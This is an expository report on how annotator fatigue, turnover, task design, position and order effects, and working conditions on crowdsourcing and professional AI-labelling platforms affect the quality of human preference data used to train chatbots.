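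A description counted as accurate if most of the other workers who checked it thought it was true, so a generic one such as "the sky is blue" could pass for many photographs. Workers did become more repetitive. The share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in their descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in their questions. Most people changed little, but about 7% of those who wrote descriptions and 2% of those who wrote questions saved effort by falling back on stock phrases that fit almost any image, which the accuracy score could not detect.

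The method also hides changes within a session. Hata and colleagues divided each person's work into equal parts, from the first task to the last. The median worker who described images spent about 23 hours on the work, so a tenth of that would be more than two hours, perhaps spread over several sittings. If workers were always sharp in the first half hour of a session and careless in the next, every part would include both careful and careless work, and accuracy would look flat over time.

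To find out why quality was so stable, Hata and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,134 workers checked image descriptions. Each task had 58 items, including three gold questions. Half the workers had to get 96% of recent gold questions right to guarantee that their work would be accepted, and the other half only 70%. Some could see their own score and the threshold, while others learned only whether their work had passed.

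Workers with the easy threshold did not do the least they could get away with. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups. The strict threshold mainly affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped after their score fell below it. Among the 300 who could see that they needed only 70%, almost everyone who fell below the line carried on, and they often brought their scores back above 96%.

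This selective departure can make a workforce's accuracy look steadier than that of its individual workers. Suppose 100 new workers start at 95% accuracy, and 30 of them get bored, slip to 80% and quit after fifty tasks. Anyone who studies only workers who complete at least 100 tasks will see 70 people who stay at 95%, and may conclude that boredom doesn't affect accuracy. Hata and colleagues compared each person with their own earlier work, so departures could not hide a decline among the people they studied. But most workers never reached 100 tasks, and those who did could stop whenever they felt tired.

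A requester can still rely on this stability to some extent. The 657 people who stayed with the description task wrote 94.5% of the descriptions, so their accuracy largely determined the dataset's accuracy. Requesters could also spot good workers early. In the question-writing task, a worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when assuming that everyone was average.

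### Falling agreement among three workers

A small labelling project in South Africa went very differently. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes how three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students trained together on 65 tweets, then worked separately through seven batches of about 500.

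Abdulmumin and colleagues measured agreement with a form of kappa, a score that subtracts the agreement people would reach by guessing:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (one in five with five labels), fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Pairs of workers therefore chose the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the seventh. More than half of the fall in kappa came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by a common convention, so publishing only that figure would have hidden the decline.

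Harder tweets don't seem to explain the drop in agreement. Kappa was nearly the same for short and long tweets, and identical for tweets that language-detection software clearly identified as Setswana and those it rated more likely to be in another language. Working speed didn't explain the drop either. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came early, while agreement was still high. They spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

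Abdulmumin and colleagues also found signs that the students were labelling tweets without paying much attention. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the last two batches, with the clearest rise in two of the three students. The change is suggestive but small. If the tweets came in random order, with the final dataset's mix of positive, negative and neutral, a careful worker would produce runs of about 1.6 on average. A student who had come to see more tweets as neutral would also produce longer runs, even if they read carefully.

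The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute, 0.80 when the gap was between a minute and a day, and 0.65 when it was longer. The average gap grew from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. Abdulmumin and colleagues link this to the university calendar. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the students spread the seventh over a month as the end of the semester approached.

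The time gap must stand in for something else, since a student who labels a tweet on Monday doesn't know that someone else will label it on Thursday. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and draw the line between labels in similar places. Three students who label the same tweet within a minute may also be sitting in the same room, where they could talk even though the software hid their labels from one another. Because the gaps grew over the course of the project, some of their apparent effect may come from other changes between March and May, such as a change in the students' interest in the work.

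### Why the long-term results differ

The tasks account for part of the difference. Workers can see whether a zebra in a photograph has stripes, so an experienced worker can answer both quickly and correctly. Whether a tweet reports bad news or expresses a negative opinion depends on where the reader draws the line, and that can shift without the reader noticing. Most of the students' disagreements were over this choice between neutral and negative.

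People sometimes contradict their own earlier answers to such questions. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of search ratings in which workers gave a different label 15% to 24% of the time when they rated a near-copy of a page they had already rated. In some collections, the inconsistency grew as more time passed between the two ratings. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, included 80 hidden repeats for each of two workers. One worker changed 24% of the labels and the other 16%. For one set of items, the second worker's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the next, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the rise looks more like a standard that changed between days than fatigue building up during a session.

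The studies also used different measures. Hata and colleagues counted true statements, which people can keep producing with less thought. Abdulmumin and colleagues counted matching labels, which become rarer if three equally careful people start to judge differently, so falling agreement doesn't prove that anyone became less accurate. Neither measure would detect a shift like the one at Bing, where a whole workforce became more generous after breakfast.

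With only three workers, one person's habits also have a large effect on average agreement. Suppose all three students agree on every tweet at first, and then one starts to differ from the other two on 30% of tweets. Two of the three pairs now agree only 70% of the time, and average agreement falls from 100% to 80%. In the much larger groups that Hata and colleagues studied, the typical worker's accuracy changed by about three percentage points between start and finish, but some people improved and others got worse, so the group averages barely changed.

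Finally, a bored worker on Mechanical Turk could close the page, and somebody else would do the remaining tasks. The three students stayed to the end, through exams and deadlines, so the later batches include any work they did while busy or bored.

Replacement workers may be no better than those who left. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, recruited workers for part of its dataset in stages through the platform Prolific. Those who joined later passed fewer quality checks in training and took longer to finish it. The researchers couldn't tell why, and from then on they recruited everyone at once.

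## How task design affects the labels

Requesters have little control over how tired workers are, but they decide how long the instructions are, how many items a batch holds, whether workers type or click, and which output goes on the left. Jain and colleagues searched their marketplace records for design choices associated with consistent answers. They grouped batches that repeated the same task so that frequently issued tasks would not dominate the results. For each feature, such as the number of words on the page, they split the groups at the median and compared how much workers disagreed in each half. Most tasks had no text box or worked examples, so for those two features they compared groups that had the feature with groups that didn't.

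About 2,300 groups remained after the researchers removed those with the most disagreement.

| Feature | Groups | Median disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 466 words or fewer on the page | 1,150 | 0.147 |
| More than 466 words | 1,149 | 0.108 |
| Fewer than 56 items | 1,148 | 0.169 |
| 56 items or more | 1,151 | 0.086 |
| No text box | 1,283 | 0.102 |
| At least one text box | 1,014 | 0.160 |
| No examples | 2,221 | 0.128 |
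| At least one example | 76 | 0.101 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but they are correlations, since nobody assigned designs to tasks at random. A requester who writes worked examples may also ask clearer questions or screen workers more strictly. The text-box result depends partly on the scoring. Two typed answers matched only if they were identical, so "New York" and "New York City" would count as a disagreement.

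The four features are also poor predictors of disagreement on any particular task. Jain and colleagues divided tasks by their level of disagreement into ten bands with equal numbers of tasks, then trained a simple program to guess a task's band from the four features. It was right 20% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. With ten bands of equal width, it was right 39% of the time. Always guessing the lowest band would have done better, because half of the tasks were in it, though the researchers considered 39% very high.

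### What carries over to preference labels

Jain and colleagues removed every task with disagreement above 0.5, mainly to exclude subjective questions with typed answers. Their counts suggest this removed about 18% of the groups. The cutoff would rarely affect a choice between two outputs, because even workers who click at random disagree only half the time. It could easily remove a task with an eight-point preference scale, because a worker who slightly prefers A and one who strongly prefers A count as disagreeing. The study therefore leaves out many of the tasks on which people have reason to differ. The workers who labelled data for InstructGPT disagreed on 27% of comparisons, about twice the median in the table.

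Of the tasks in these records, rating tasks are the most similar to preference labelling. Neither the length of the page nor the number of items made a significant difference for them. Both mattered much more when workers had to gather information, such as by looking up a company's website. Because the comparison for rating tasks included only those tasks, it could have missed a modest effect. Still, this study gives developers no good reason to expect that longer guidelines or bigger batches will make preference labels more consistent.

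The median task took 119 seconds with buttons alone and 286 seconds with a text box, so a developer who wants workers to justify each preference in writing needs much more worker time.

### Why larger batches had less disagreement

Disagreement in the larger batches was about half that in the smaller ones. This does not show whether long sessions tire people, because it does not compare long sessions with short ones. A batch counted as large if it had at least 56 items, which one person could finish in 40 minutes at the average pace estimated for Bing's workers, and several people often share a batch.

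Jain and colleagues suggest that workers disagree less in large batches because they improve with practice, or because large batches attract more serious workers, who can read the instructions once and then keep going. Shared shortcuts would also reduce disagreement, because workers who all follow the same cue agree even when it misleads them. Workers completed tasks faster in batches of more than 30 items, with a median of 136 seconds compared with 230 in smaller batches, but either practice or shortcuts could explain that.

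Including items with known answers throughout the batch could help distinguish these explanations. If workers were improving with practice, each worker's accuracy would rise. If the cause were self-selection, careless workers would leave while each worker's accuracy stayed level. If workers were using shortcuts, they would agree more often but become less accurate on items where the shortcut fails. Jain and colleagues couldn't run this test because they had no items with known answers.

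The Mechanical Turk study by Hata and colleagues offers some support for self-selection, because workers' accuracy changed little over time and their first five tasks predicted their later accuracy well. Those workers were labelling images, though, where the right answer is usually visible. Shortcuts are a bigger worry when workers compare chatbot replies, because every pair offers an easy cue, such as length, and workers seldom find out that they chose badly.

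### The advantage of the left-hand side

Preference tasks often show two outputs side by side, and position alone can affect the choice. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained workers the same page of search results in two versions, one on the usual white background and the other on a neon green that made the text hard to read. Half the workers saw the green page on the left, and 32% of them said they preferred it, compared with 21% of those who saw it on the right.

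The simplest explanation is that 11% of workers always chose the left-hand page and the rest ignored position. But some workers may always have chosen the right-hand page, which would cancel out an equal number who always chose the left. If nobody who compared the pages preferred the green one, then 32% of workers always chose left and 21% always chose right, so 53% were not comparing the pages. The experiment can't show where the share of workers who chose by position lies between 11% and 53%.

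Experienced workers showed a much smaller bias. Thomas and colleagues collected more than 50,000 preferences on about 5,000 pairs of result pages, showing each pair five times in each arrangement. A page gained about 2% from being on the left. They attributed the smaller effect to the workers' experience, though the pages were different too. Even 2% can matter when two versions of a system are nearly equal, so they advise requesters to show each system equally often on each side. This protects the average over a dataset, but if a pair of chatbot replies gets only one label, that label still includes any advantage the left-hand reply gained from its position.

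### How earlier items affect later ones

In *How One Microtask Affects Another*, Newell and Ruths tested whether the items a worker has just seen change how they label the next ones. In their first experiment, 476 Mechanical Turk workers were asked to give five descriptive labels to each of ten images. In the main comparison, some workers started with five images of food and others with five images of activities such as dance and sport. Everyone then labelled the same five images of meals from different parts of the world.

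To measure the effect, the researchers used total variational distance, the share of two distributions that doesn't overlap:

θ = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p(x) is the probability that a worker gives answer x after the food images, and q(x) is the probability after the other images. The sum runs over all answers. If 70% of workers choose output A after one set of items and 60% after another, the distance is half the sum of 0.1 and 0.1, or 10%.

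Free-text labels allow too many possible answers to estimate each one's probability well from a small sample. Newell and Ruths instead trained a program to guess, from a worker's labels for the shared images, which images that worker had seen first. The best possible guesser would be right with probability (1 + θ) / 2, so a real program's accuracy sets a lower limit on the distance θ. Their program was right about 76% of the time, so θ was at least 51.3%.

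A second experiment, with 1,666 workers, compared food with kitchen objects and found a distance of at least 30.6%. The researchers rotated the order of the shared images to see how long the effect lasted, and found that it fell from 28.1% for the first shared image to 12.4% for the fifth. A note naming a funder interested in food or in objects had no measurable effect by this method. The researchers got a similar effect (36.1%) only when they told workers the study's purpose and made them pick that purpose from a list before starting.

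In the first experiment, workers who started with images of food mentioned food less often when describing later images, but they used a wider range of food words, and more specific ones. Seeing a run of similar images seems to have changed which details they noticed.

A worker who has just checked five programming answers for errors might likewise look for factual mistakes in the next pair of essays and pay less attention to style. Newell and Ruths didn't test preferences, and a choice between two outputs leaves less room for variation than a free choice of words, so their percentages don't apply directly to preference data. But the effect also occurs with simpler labels. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found that labels in three crowdsourced datasets depended on the preceding item. Workers sometimes tended to repeat the last label and sometimes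 to avoid it. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues) also found that workers' judgements changed with the order of the items.

As with anchoring at Bing, these effects mostly become random error if the software shuffles the items separately for each worker. If everyone sees the same order, the same earlier items influence everyone, and they may agree on a label they would not have given in another order.

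A task's difficulty may matter less than its content. *Task Sequence Design*, by Yin, Chen and Sun, found that workers in a three-task sequence did about equally well on a task whether it followed an easier or a harder one. The pay for all the earlier tasks did affect the quality of later work.

### Breaks and interruptions

A break may refresh a bored worker, but it also interrupts one who has settled into the task. *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested short breaks on Mechanical Turk. Workers rated Wikipedia articles, decided whether database entries should be merged, or identified the subjects of images. Some had no breaks, some got a comic to read, and others could bet part of their earnings in a game with fair odds. Each of the nine combinations of task and break condition had 30 workers. All workers had at least an hour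 of work available, and pay was the same with or without breaks.

The researchers measured how much work people did before they left. For article rating, their regression estimates imply that workers did about three times as much with the game as without breaks, and four and a half times as much with the comic. For merging entries, the comic nearly tripled the work done, but the game made no significant difference. For images, the game roughly halved the work done. That task needed only quick yes-or-no judgements, and the researchers suspect that the game was just a distraction. With 30 people per group, the multiples are very uncertain. Accuracy and speed improved slightly with breaks, but not significantly.

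Two years later the same researchers published a fuller study, *And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015), which used a dice game and a story told in instalments as diversions. According to a reader's notes on the paper, *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, workers got a diversion about every ten minutes, and about 20% more of them stayed with the article-rating task. Accuracy didn't change. Newell and Ruths report in their review of earlier research that the diversions also made people work faster, and that the benefits were greater for more demanding tasks.

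Comparing two long chatbot replies is more like rating an article than naming the subject of a photograph, so short breaks might lead workers to stay longer. A developer would then get more labels from people who already know the guidelines, but fewer people would produce the labels. These experiments give no good reason to expect the breaks to improve workers' judgement.

An interruption that simply gets in the way can slow workers down. Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work*, had people answer a series of questions about an illustrated map, and interrupted them with either a delay or a task about a different map. Workers took longer over the next task after either interruption. As Newell and Ruths point out, the experiment didn't test whether their answers got worse.

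*Chain Reactions*, a series of experiments on writing tasks, suggests that the best task order depends on how complex the tasks are. People did simple tasks faster after others of the same type, but found complex tasks less demanding after tasks on the same content. For preference labels, this might favour grouping pairs by topic, though earlier pairs would then be more likely to influence how workers judge later ones.

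Workers also interrupt their own sessions. At Bing, Thomas and colleagues found that more than half of the workers used more than one application within any twelve-minute window. A developer who adds a game every ten minutes may interrupt people who have just come back from another job.

### Ratings or rankings

A developer can ask workers to score each output separately, to choose between two, or to rank several. Separate scores depend heavily on who gives them. In the Bing data, after Thomas and colleagues allowed for the number of ratings already given in a session, workers' baselines ranged from 7 to 79 on the 100-point scale, with 13 points between the first and third quartiles. If a strict worker at the first quartile scores the better output and a lenient one at the third quartile scores the worse, the worse output starts 13 points ahead, or about half a step on the five-point scale.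 A direct comparison avoids this problem because one person judges both outputs. However, it is subject to the left-side bias, and a plain choice doesn't record how much better the winner was.

Ranking all the outputs, as workers did for InstructGPT, produces more comparisons than picking the best one, even though workers read the same text. With five outputs, picking the best gives four comparisons, naming the best two in order gives seven, and a full ranking gives ten. But the extra comparisons may be less reliable.

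*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) tried two of these formats at Google. Six trained workers, paid by the day, judged sets of five summaries of web articles. In one format they picked the best summary, and in the other they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked, using a new interface that could highlight matching words in the article and the summaries. Each format covered 500 articles, and three workers judged the summaries of each article.

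Average agreement on the best summary, measured by kappa, was 0.59 when workers picked one and 0.46 when they ranked several. If workers chose each of the five positions equally often, these scores would mean that two workers named the same summary about 67% and 57% of the time. Gooding and colleagues think ranking demanded more mental effort, and workers did take longer over it. But workers had used the interface for picking one summary for at least six months, and the ranking interface was new to them. Kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 rankings, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the gap. Because the experiment changed the format, the interface and the articles together, it can't show how much of the drop came from ranking.

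The workers' opinions of the new interface were a poor guide to its value. All six said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it and another highlighted 509 words. Gooding and colleagues suggest that workers may praise a tool because they depend on the employer who built it. They also found that agreement was related to how often workers changed their top choice. A developer could record these changes as a sign that the choice was difficult, since the final label doesn't capture difficulty.

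### Ties and forced choices

Pairs of responses that are close in quality are common in preference data, and they are harder to label consistently. Gooding and colleagues cite an earlier RLHF project on summaries in which researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. If the software requires a winner, a worker who sees no difference has to choose on some other basis.

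Suppose that length is unrelated to quality in 100 pairs of outputs, and that a worker can see a difference in quality in 60 of them. The longer output wins 30 of those 60. If the worker picks the longer output in the other 40, it wins 70 of the 100. A reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula could then learn an advantage for length of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, that comes entirely from the pairs on which the worker had no opinion. If the worker could mark those 40 as ties, and the developer left them out, the advantage would be zero.

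A tired worker can press a tie button without reading anything. If these careless ties are equally common on all kinds of pairs, discarding ties mainly leaves the developer with fewer labels. But workers would probably press the button more on long or difficult pairs, and the remaining data would then contain too few of those pairs. Discarding ties also loses information when two outputs are equally good. A developer can keep that information by counting a tie as half a win for each output, which pulls their scores together. Careless ties then do more harm, because they train the reward model to score a good answer and a bad one equally.

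### The length of the outputs

Long outputs tempt workers to skip some of the reading. At an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, reading two 400-word replies takes more than three minutes, even without checking any facts. Reading nine 300-word replies to rank them takes more than eleven minutes, and by the end the worker may have forgotten the first. Workers who read only the openings or look only at the layout will make directional errors.

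Jain and colleagues found less disagreement on tasks with longer pages, which they think had more detailed instructions. A worker can read instructions once and apply them to every item, but has to read the text of each new pair, so the finding doesn't show that workers will label long outputs reliably. In their records, tasks with more words on the page did not take significantly longer to complete. If preference labels also took no longer as outputs grew, that would strongly suggest that workers were not reading to the end.

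## How AI labelling differs from ordinary microtasks

Most of the evidence on attention and turnover comes from people who tagged images, rated web pages or answered surveys, often for a few cents per task. Someone who judges chatbot replies in 2026 may be a lawyer on an hourly contract, with computer software timing their work to the second. Whether an earlier finding applies to that person depends on what caused the behaviour it describes.

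### The workers behind InstructGPT

The people who labelled data for InstructGPT were already quite unlike a microtask crowd. Ouyang and colleagues found them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers on each task. They also looked for a score of 6 out of 7 on replies that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. Both cut-offs were flexible. Selecting for agreement with the researchers favoured people who shared their taste as well as people who read carefully.

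The successful candidates got training, detailed instructions and a chat room where the researchers answered questions. Their work was also more demanding than most microtasks. Before ranking the outputs for a prompt, they gave each one a quality score and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The full list had 12 questions, so a worker who answered all of them for nine outputs would give 108 answers before ranking them.

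Both the questions and the instructions changed during the project. Workers had to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but reverse that priority for the final evaluations. The same person could therefore judge the same pair of responses differently at the two stages, even if equally attentive both times. Anyone looking for fatigue in such data would first have to account for changes in the instructions.

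Nineteen of the workers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. They generally enjoyed the task and thought the pay was fair, though some found the work repetitive. Since about half of the team didn't answer, the survey may have missed the most bored workers.

Not all early preference data came from hand-picked teams. Anthropic recruited some of its crowd workers in 2022 through Mechanical Turk.

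### Professionals, rubrics and tasks that take hours

Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes how the data vendors Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing sign up bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some for hundreds of dollars an hour. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. That would pay for about three hours of work at $45 an hour or a little over six at $21, two rates that Mercor workers have reported. The average contractor may therefore work only part of the day, although a few may work very long hours.

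Some AI labelling is still low-paid piecework. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report, quotes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 cents a task. Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, lists expert work at $30 to $50 an hour. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. For people paid by the task, conditions are much like those on Mechanical Turk, so the older findings probably apply with little change.

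Some labelling has also moved in-house. Stan (2026) reports in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that Meta drafted engineers from a 6,500-person unit to label data, which greatly annoyed them. Salaried staff may stay longer than contractors, but they may still label inattentively.

The most detailed account of the professional work is Dzieza (2026), *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, a joint article for The Verge and New York Magazine. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. People who agree to talk to a reporter may be unhappier than their colleagues, though one interviewee was a playwright who made $10,000 a month.

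On one Mercor project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, the ideal reply to each, and a rubric for grading other replies. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Some projects accepted only prompts that the client's model failed, so workers first had to find its weaknesses.

With rubrics, inattention matters more when a worker writes the criteria than when a worker checks replies against them. A rubric for the question about why bread rises might include the criterion "names the gas as carbon dioxide", which a tired worker can check almost as well as a fresh one. But if the rubric's writer forgets that criterion, and the model produces 50 replies to the prompt during training, every reply that gives the gas as oxygen goes unpenalized for the mistake. A careless preference label adds only one faulty comparison to the data.

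Vendors still need people to judge outputs directly. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, Horgan (2026) reproduces a recruiting email in which Mercor says its "generalists" write prompts and reference answers and also grade model output. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* likens the work to editing, because it involves judging whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured.

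*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked guides, Slack channels and prompts to describe an OpenAI project that is closer to the classic preference task. Hundreds of contractors read real users' requests to ChatGPT, sometimes with the whole conversation. They summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. Writing a summary and a critique makes it harder to skim than a single click would, at least for someone who writes them without help. The contractors choose their own tasks from a dashboard, so they may be able to avoid the long ones.

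The table compares AI labelling with ordinary microtasks. Bing's search raters, who had hourly pay, long guidelines and regular audits, fall somewhere between the two.

| Feature | Ordinary microtasks | Professional AI labelling, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Seconds or minutes | Up to several hours for a prompt, reply and rubric |
| Reading | An image, a web page or a short text | A prompt or whole conversation, and often several replies |
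| Pay | Usually per item | Often hourly, with a target time for each task |
| Screening | Approval rate or a short test | Interview with an AI, background check, often a professional background |
| Training | Instructions on the page | Guides and onboarding calls, of uneven quality |
| Monitoring | Gold questions | Time-tracking software and reviews by other workers |
| Session length | Workers stop when they like | Depends heavily on when tasks arrive |
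| Correct answer | Often visible, as in a photograph | Seldom for a preference, more often for one item in a rubric |

### Time limits and irregular hours

Long tasks make attention harder to measure. On the 2017 marketplace, the median task with only buttons took about two minutes, so a worker could finish about 100 in three and a half hours. If one in twenty were a gold question, the requester would have five checks on that worker. One of the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed had three and a half hours for a single task. If that worker stops concentrating halfway through, the requester has no sequence of labels that could reveal it.

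Mercor tracks its contractors' time closely through a program called Insightful, which they install on their computers. The program records what they do and prompts them to confirm that they are working if they don't type for a few minutes. Mercor can deduct time that the program classifies as unproductive. Reading two long replies involves almost no typing, so workers who read carefully may appear idle.

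The records may also understate how long people work. A television producer told Dzieza that he turned the program off while reading instructions, and kept working unpaid when he ran over the target time, because colleagues who admitted to overruns had disappeared from the project the next day. A developer therefore can't conclude from short recorded times that workers skimmed. Hourly pay wouldn't remove the pressure to hurry either, since a worker who is too slow can lose the job.

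This pressure tends to increase as projects go on. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that requirements grew, target times shrank and pay fell. One retail expert's target dropped from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. Workers who speed up on these projects may therefore be meeting a new deadline rather than growing tired or practised, as they might on ordinary platforms.

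Workers outside Mercor also complain about time. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 longer interviews. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The union, which ran the survey with TechEquity, campaigns for these workers, and the respondents included people who rate search results, so the percentages are better evidence that the problems exist than of how common they are across the industry.

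In the same survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when none were available. Waiting affects people's hours as well as their income. On one of the projects in Dzieza's article, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and workers dropped whatever they were doing to claim them before they ran out. Tasks often arrived in the evening. One worker asked how long a batch would last, and another also wanted to know, to see whether there would be a chance to sleep. Nobody answered, and the workers exchanged tips for staying awake.

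A tired worker on Mechanical Turk could stop and find similar work the next day. On a project where the tasks may be gone by morning, stopping can mean losing paid work, so people probably do more of their labelling while exhausted. Time of day affected ratings even at Bing, where workers didn't have to compete for tasks. For preference labels, the main worry is that a worker will be too tired to finish reading the second reply.

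The race for tasks also affects whose judgement enters the data. If the software gives each task to whoever claims it first, people who are always available and work fast will supply most of the labels. The same imbalance appeared on the 2017 marketplace, where its cause was weaker.

### When a whole project ends

Workers leave an ordinary microtask platform gradually, whereas an AI labelling project can lose its whole workforce in a day if the developer cancels it. At the half-life of 404 days estimated for Mechanical Turk, a pool of 1,000 workers would lose about 50 in a month, and newcomers would replace them.

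People in the industry told Dzieza that such cancellations follow from how developers buy data. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and asks a vendor for data. The vendor recruits chemists, who work until they finish a first batch. Work then stops while the developer trains on the batch and checks the result. If the developer wants more, it often wants something slightly different, and the new instructions may take longer to follow than the vendor's price allowed for. The vendor then cuts pay or asks people to hurry. After another batch and another pause, the developer may decide it has enough data, switch vendors, or ask only for organic chemists.

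Vendors often get little warning themselves. A senior employee at one vendor told Dzieza that clients "want to keep us in the dark", and that a purchase can fall through after a thousand people have completed their training. A Mercor spokesperson described the work as project-based and said it can "extend, pause, or end at any time". She attributed many of the complaints to people expecting a full-time job.

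One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had been on her first Mercor project for two days when the company paused it, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She liked the work and wanted to continue, but in a log of worker activity she would look the same as someone who tried the job briefly and lost interest. A short worker lifetime on these platforms is therefore weak evidence of boredom, because the client may have cut the work short.

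A much larger project, Mercor's Musen, ended on November 11, 2025. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor told thousands of contractors the project was over because its scope had changed. They soon received offers to join a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour, down from $21. A graphic designer who switched told Dzieza that the job, tagging Instagram videos for Meta, was exactly the same. This work wasn't preference labelling, but Mercor also recruits people who judge chatbots.

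The Musen case shows that turnover is hard for clients to measure. Many of Nova's workers had come from Musen, so a client who treated them as a new workforce would overestimate turnover. But the two groups did differ, because a 24% pay cut drives away people with better options. Katya, for example, turned the offer down. To count how many workers were replaced, a client would need worker identifiers that stay the same across projects.

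Vendors also remove people individually and without notice. Workers on Surge AI's platform, Data Annotation Tech, told Dzieza that they learn they have been dismissed when they log in and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death". Longreads (2026) excerpted a television writer's account of a project whose interface, Slack channel and documents all disappeared without a message.

These dismissals remove different kinds of workers than ordinary departures do. In the Mechanical Turk experiment with a strict accuracy threshold, most of the people who left had fallen below it, so the departures raised the average quality of the remaining workers. Removing people for slowness could lower it, because careful readers take longer. A cancellation removes good and bad workers alike, and unless some of them return, nobody who knows the old project remains to help the newcomers. Unless the developer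 keeps some of the old items to give to the new workers, it also can't compare the two groups' answers on the same items.

Improvements in the models can also end a project. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he could barely manage one because the model now answered his most obscure questions correctly. His colleagues slowed down too, and the project closed. To someone who saw only the output figures, the slowdown would look like fatigue. Preference data could be misread in the same way. Better models produce replies that are harder to tell apart, so workers may disagree more even when they read just as carefully.

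Sometimes a whole labelling supplier shuts down. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the labelling firm Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Mechanical Turk had closed a few weeks earlier. Amazon also removed Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two services through which companies ordered labels and human reviews, so customers who relied on them had to find other workers. Similar platforms survive but have moved towards AI work. Prolific, which many academics use for surveys, now recruits people to train models.

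### Workers who use chatbots

A worker under pressure can also hand the job to a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that up to 46% of workers asked to summarise research abstracts on Mechanical Turk had used a language model. Summarising an abstract takes a person several minutes and a chatbot a few seconds. A lazy worker has less need of a chatbot when choosing between two replies, because guessing takes one click. A chatbot is more tempting when the worker must also explain the choice in writing.

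Evidence of chatbot use on the professional platforms is anecdotal. All the data companies forbid chatbots, and their employees told Dzieza that they constantly battle to keep AI-written work out. Time limits make this harder. When the retail expert's target fell to three and a half hours, she switched off the tracking software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT to help her write a prompt that a model couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot whether the prompt sounded like AI, and had it reworded to seem more human.

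Errors in preference data are dangerous when workers share them. Two bored workers who guess will often disagree, but two who paste the replies into the same chatbot will mostly get the same verdict. Suppose workers normally agree on 73% of pairs of replies, and 46% of them start using one chatbot that always gives the same answer for a given pair. Both workers will be chatbot users on about 21% of pairs. If agreement on the rest stays at 73%, the overall rate rises to about 79%, and a manager who tracked only agreement would think quality had improved.

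A worker who lets a chatbot choose may produce labels no worse than a tired person's. But developers often buy human labels to get something that AI judges can't provide. Microsoft AI, for example, used them to help counter its AI judges' bias toward long, heavily styled answers. If the workers had consulted a chatbot with the same bias, their labels would have contained some of it.

### Which crowdsourcing findings carry over

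The conclusions below about professional platforms are inferences from working conditions, not measurements of preference data. Most of the findings on ordinary microtasks should apply unchanged to people who label AI outputs for a few cents each.

| Finding from ordinary microtasks | In AI labelling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of workers are active on only one day | Likely to weaken | Interviews and contracts put off casual visitors, though a client can still end a project within days |
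| A small group does most of the work | Likely to carry over | Where workers race for tasks, the fastest and most available get the largest share |
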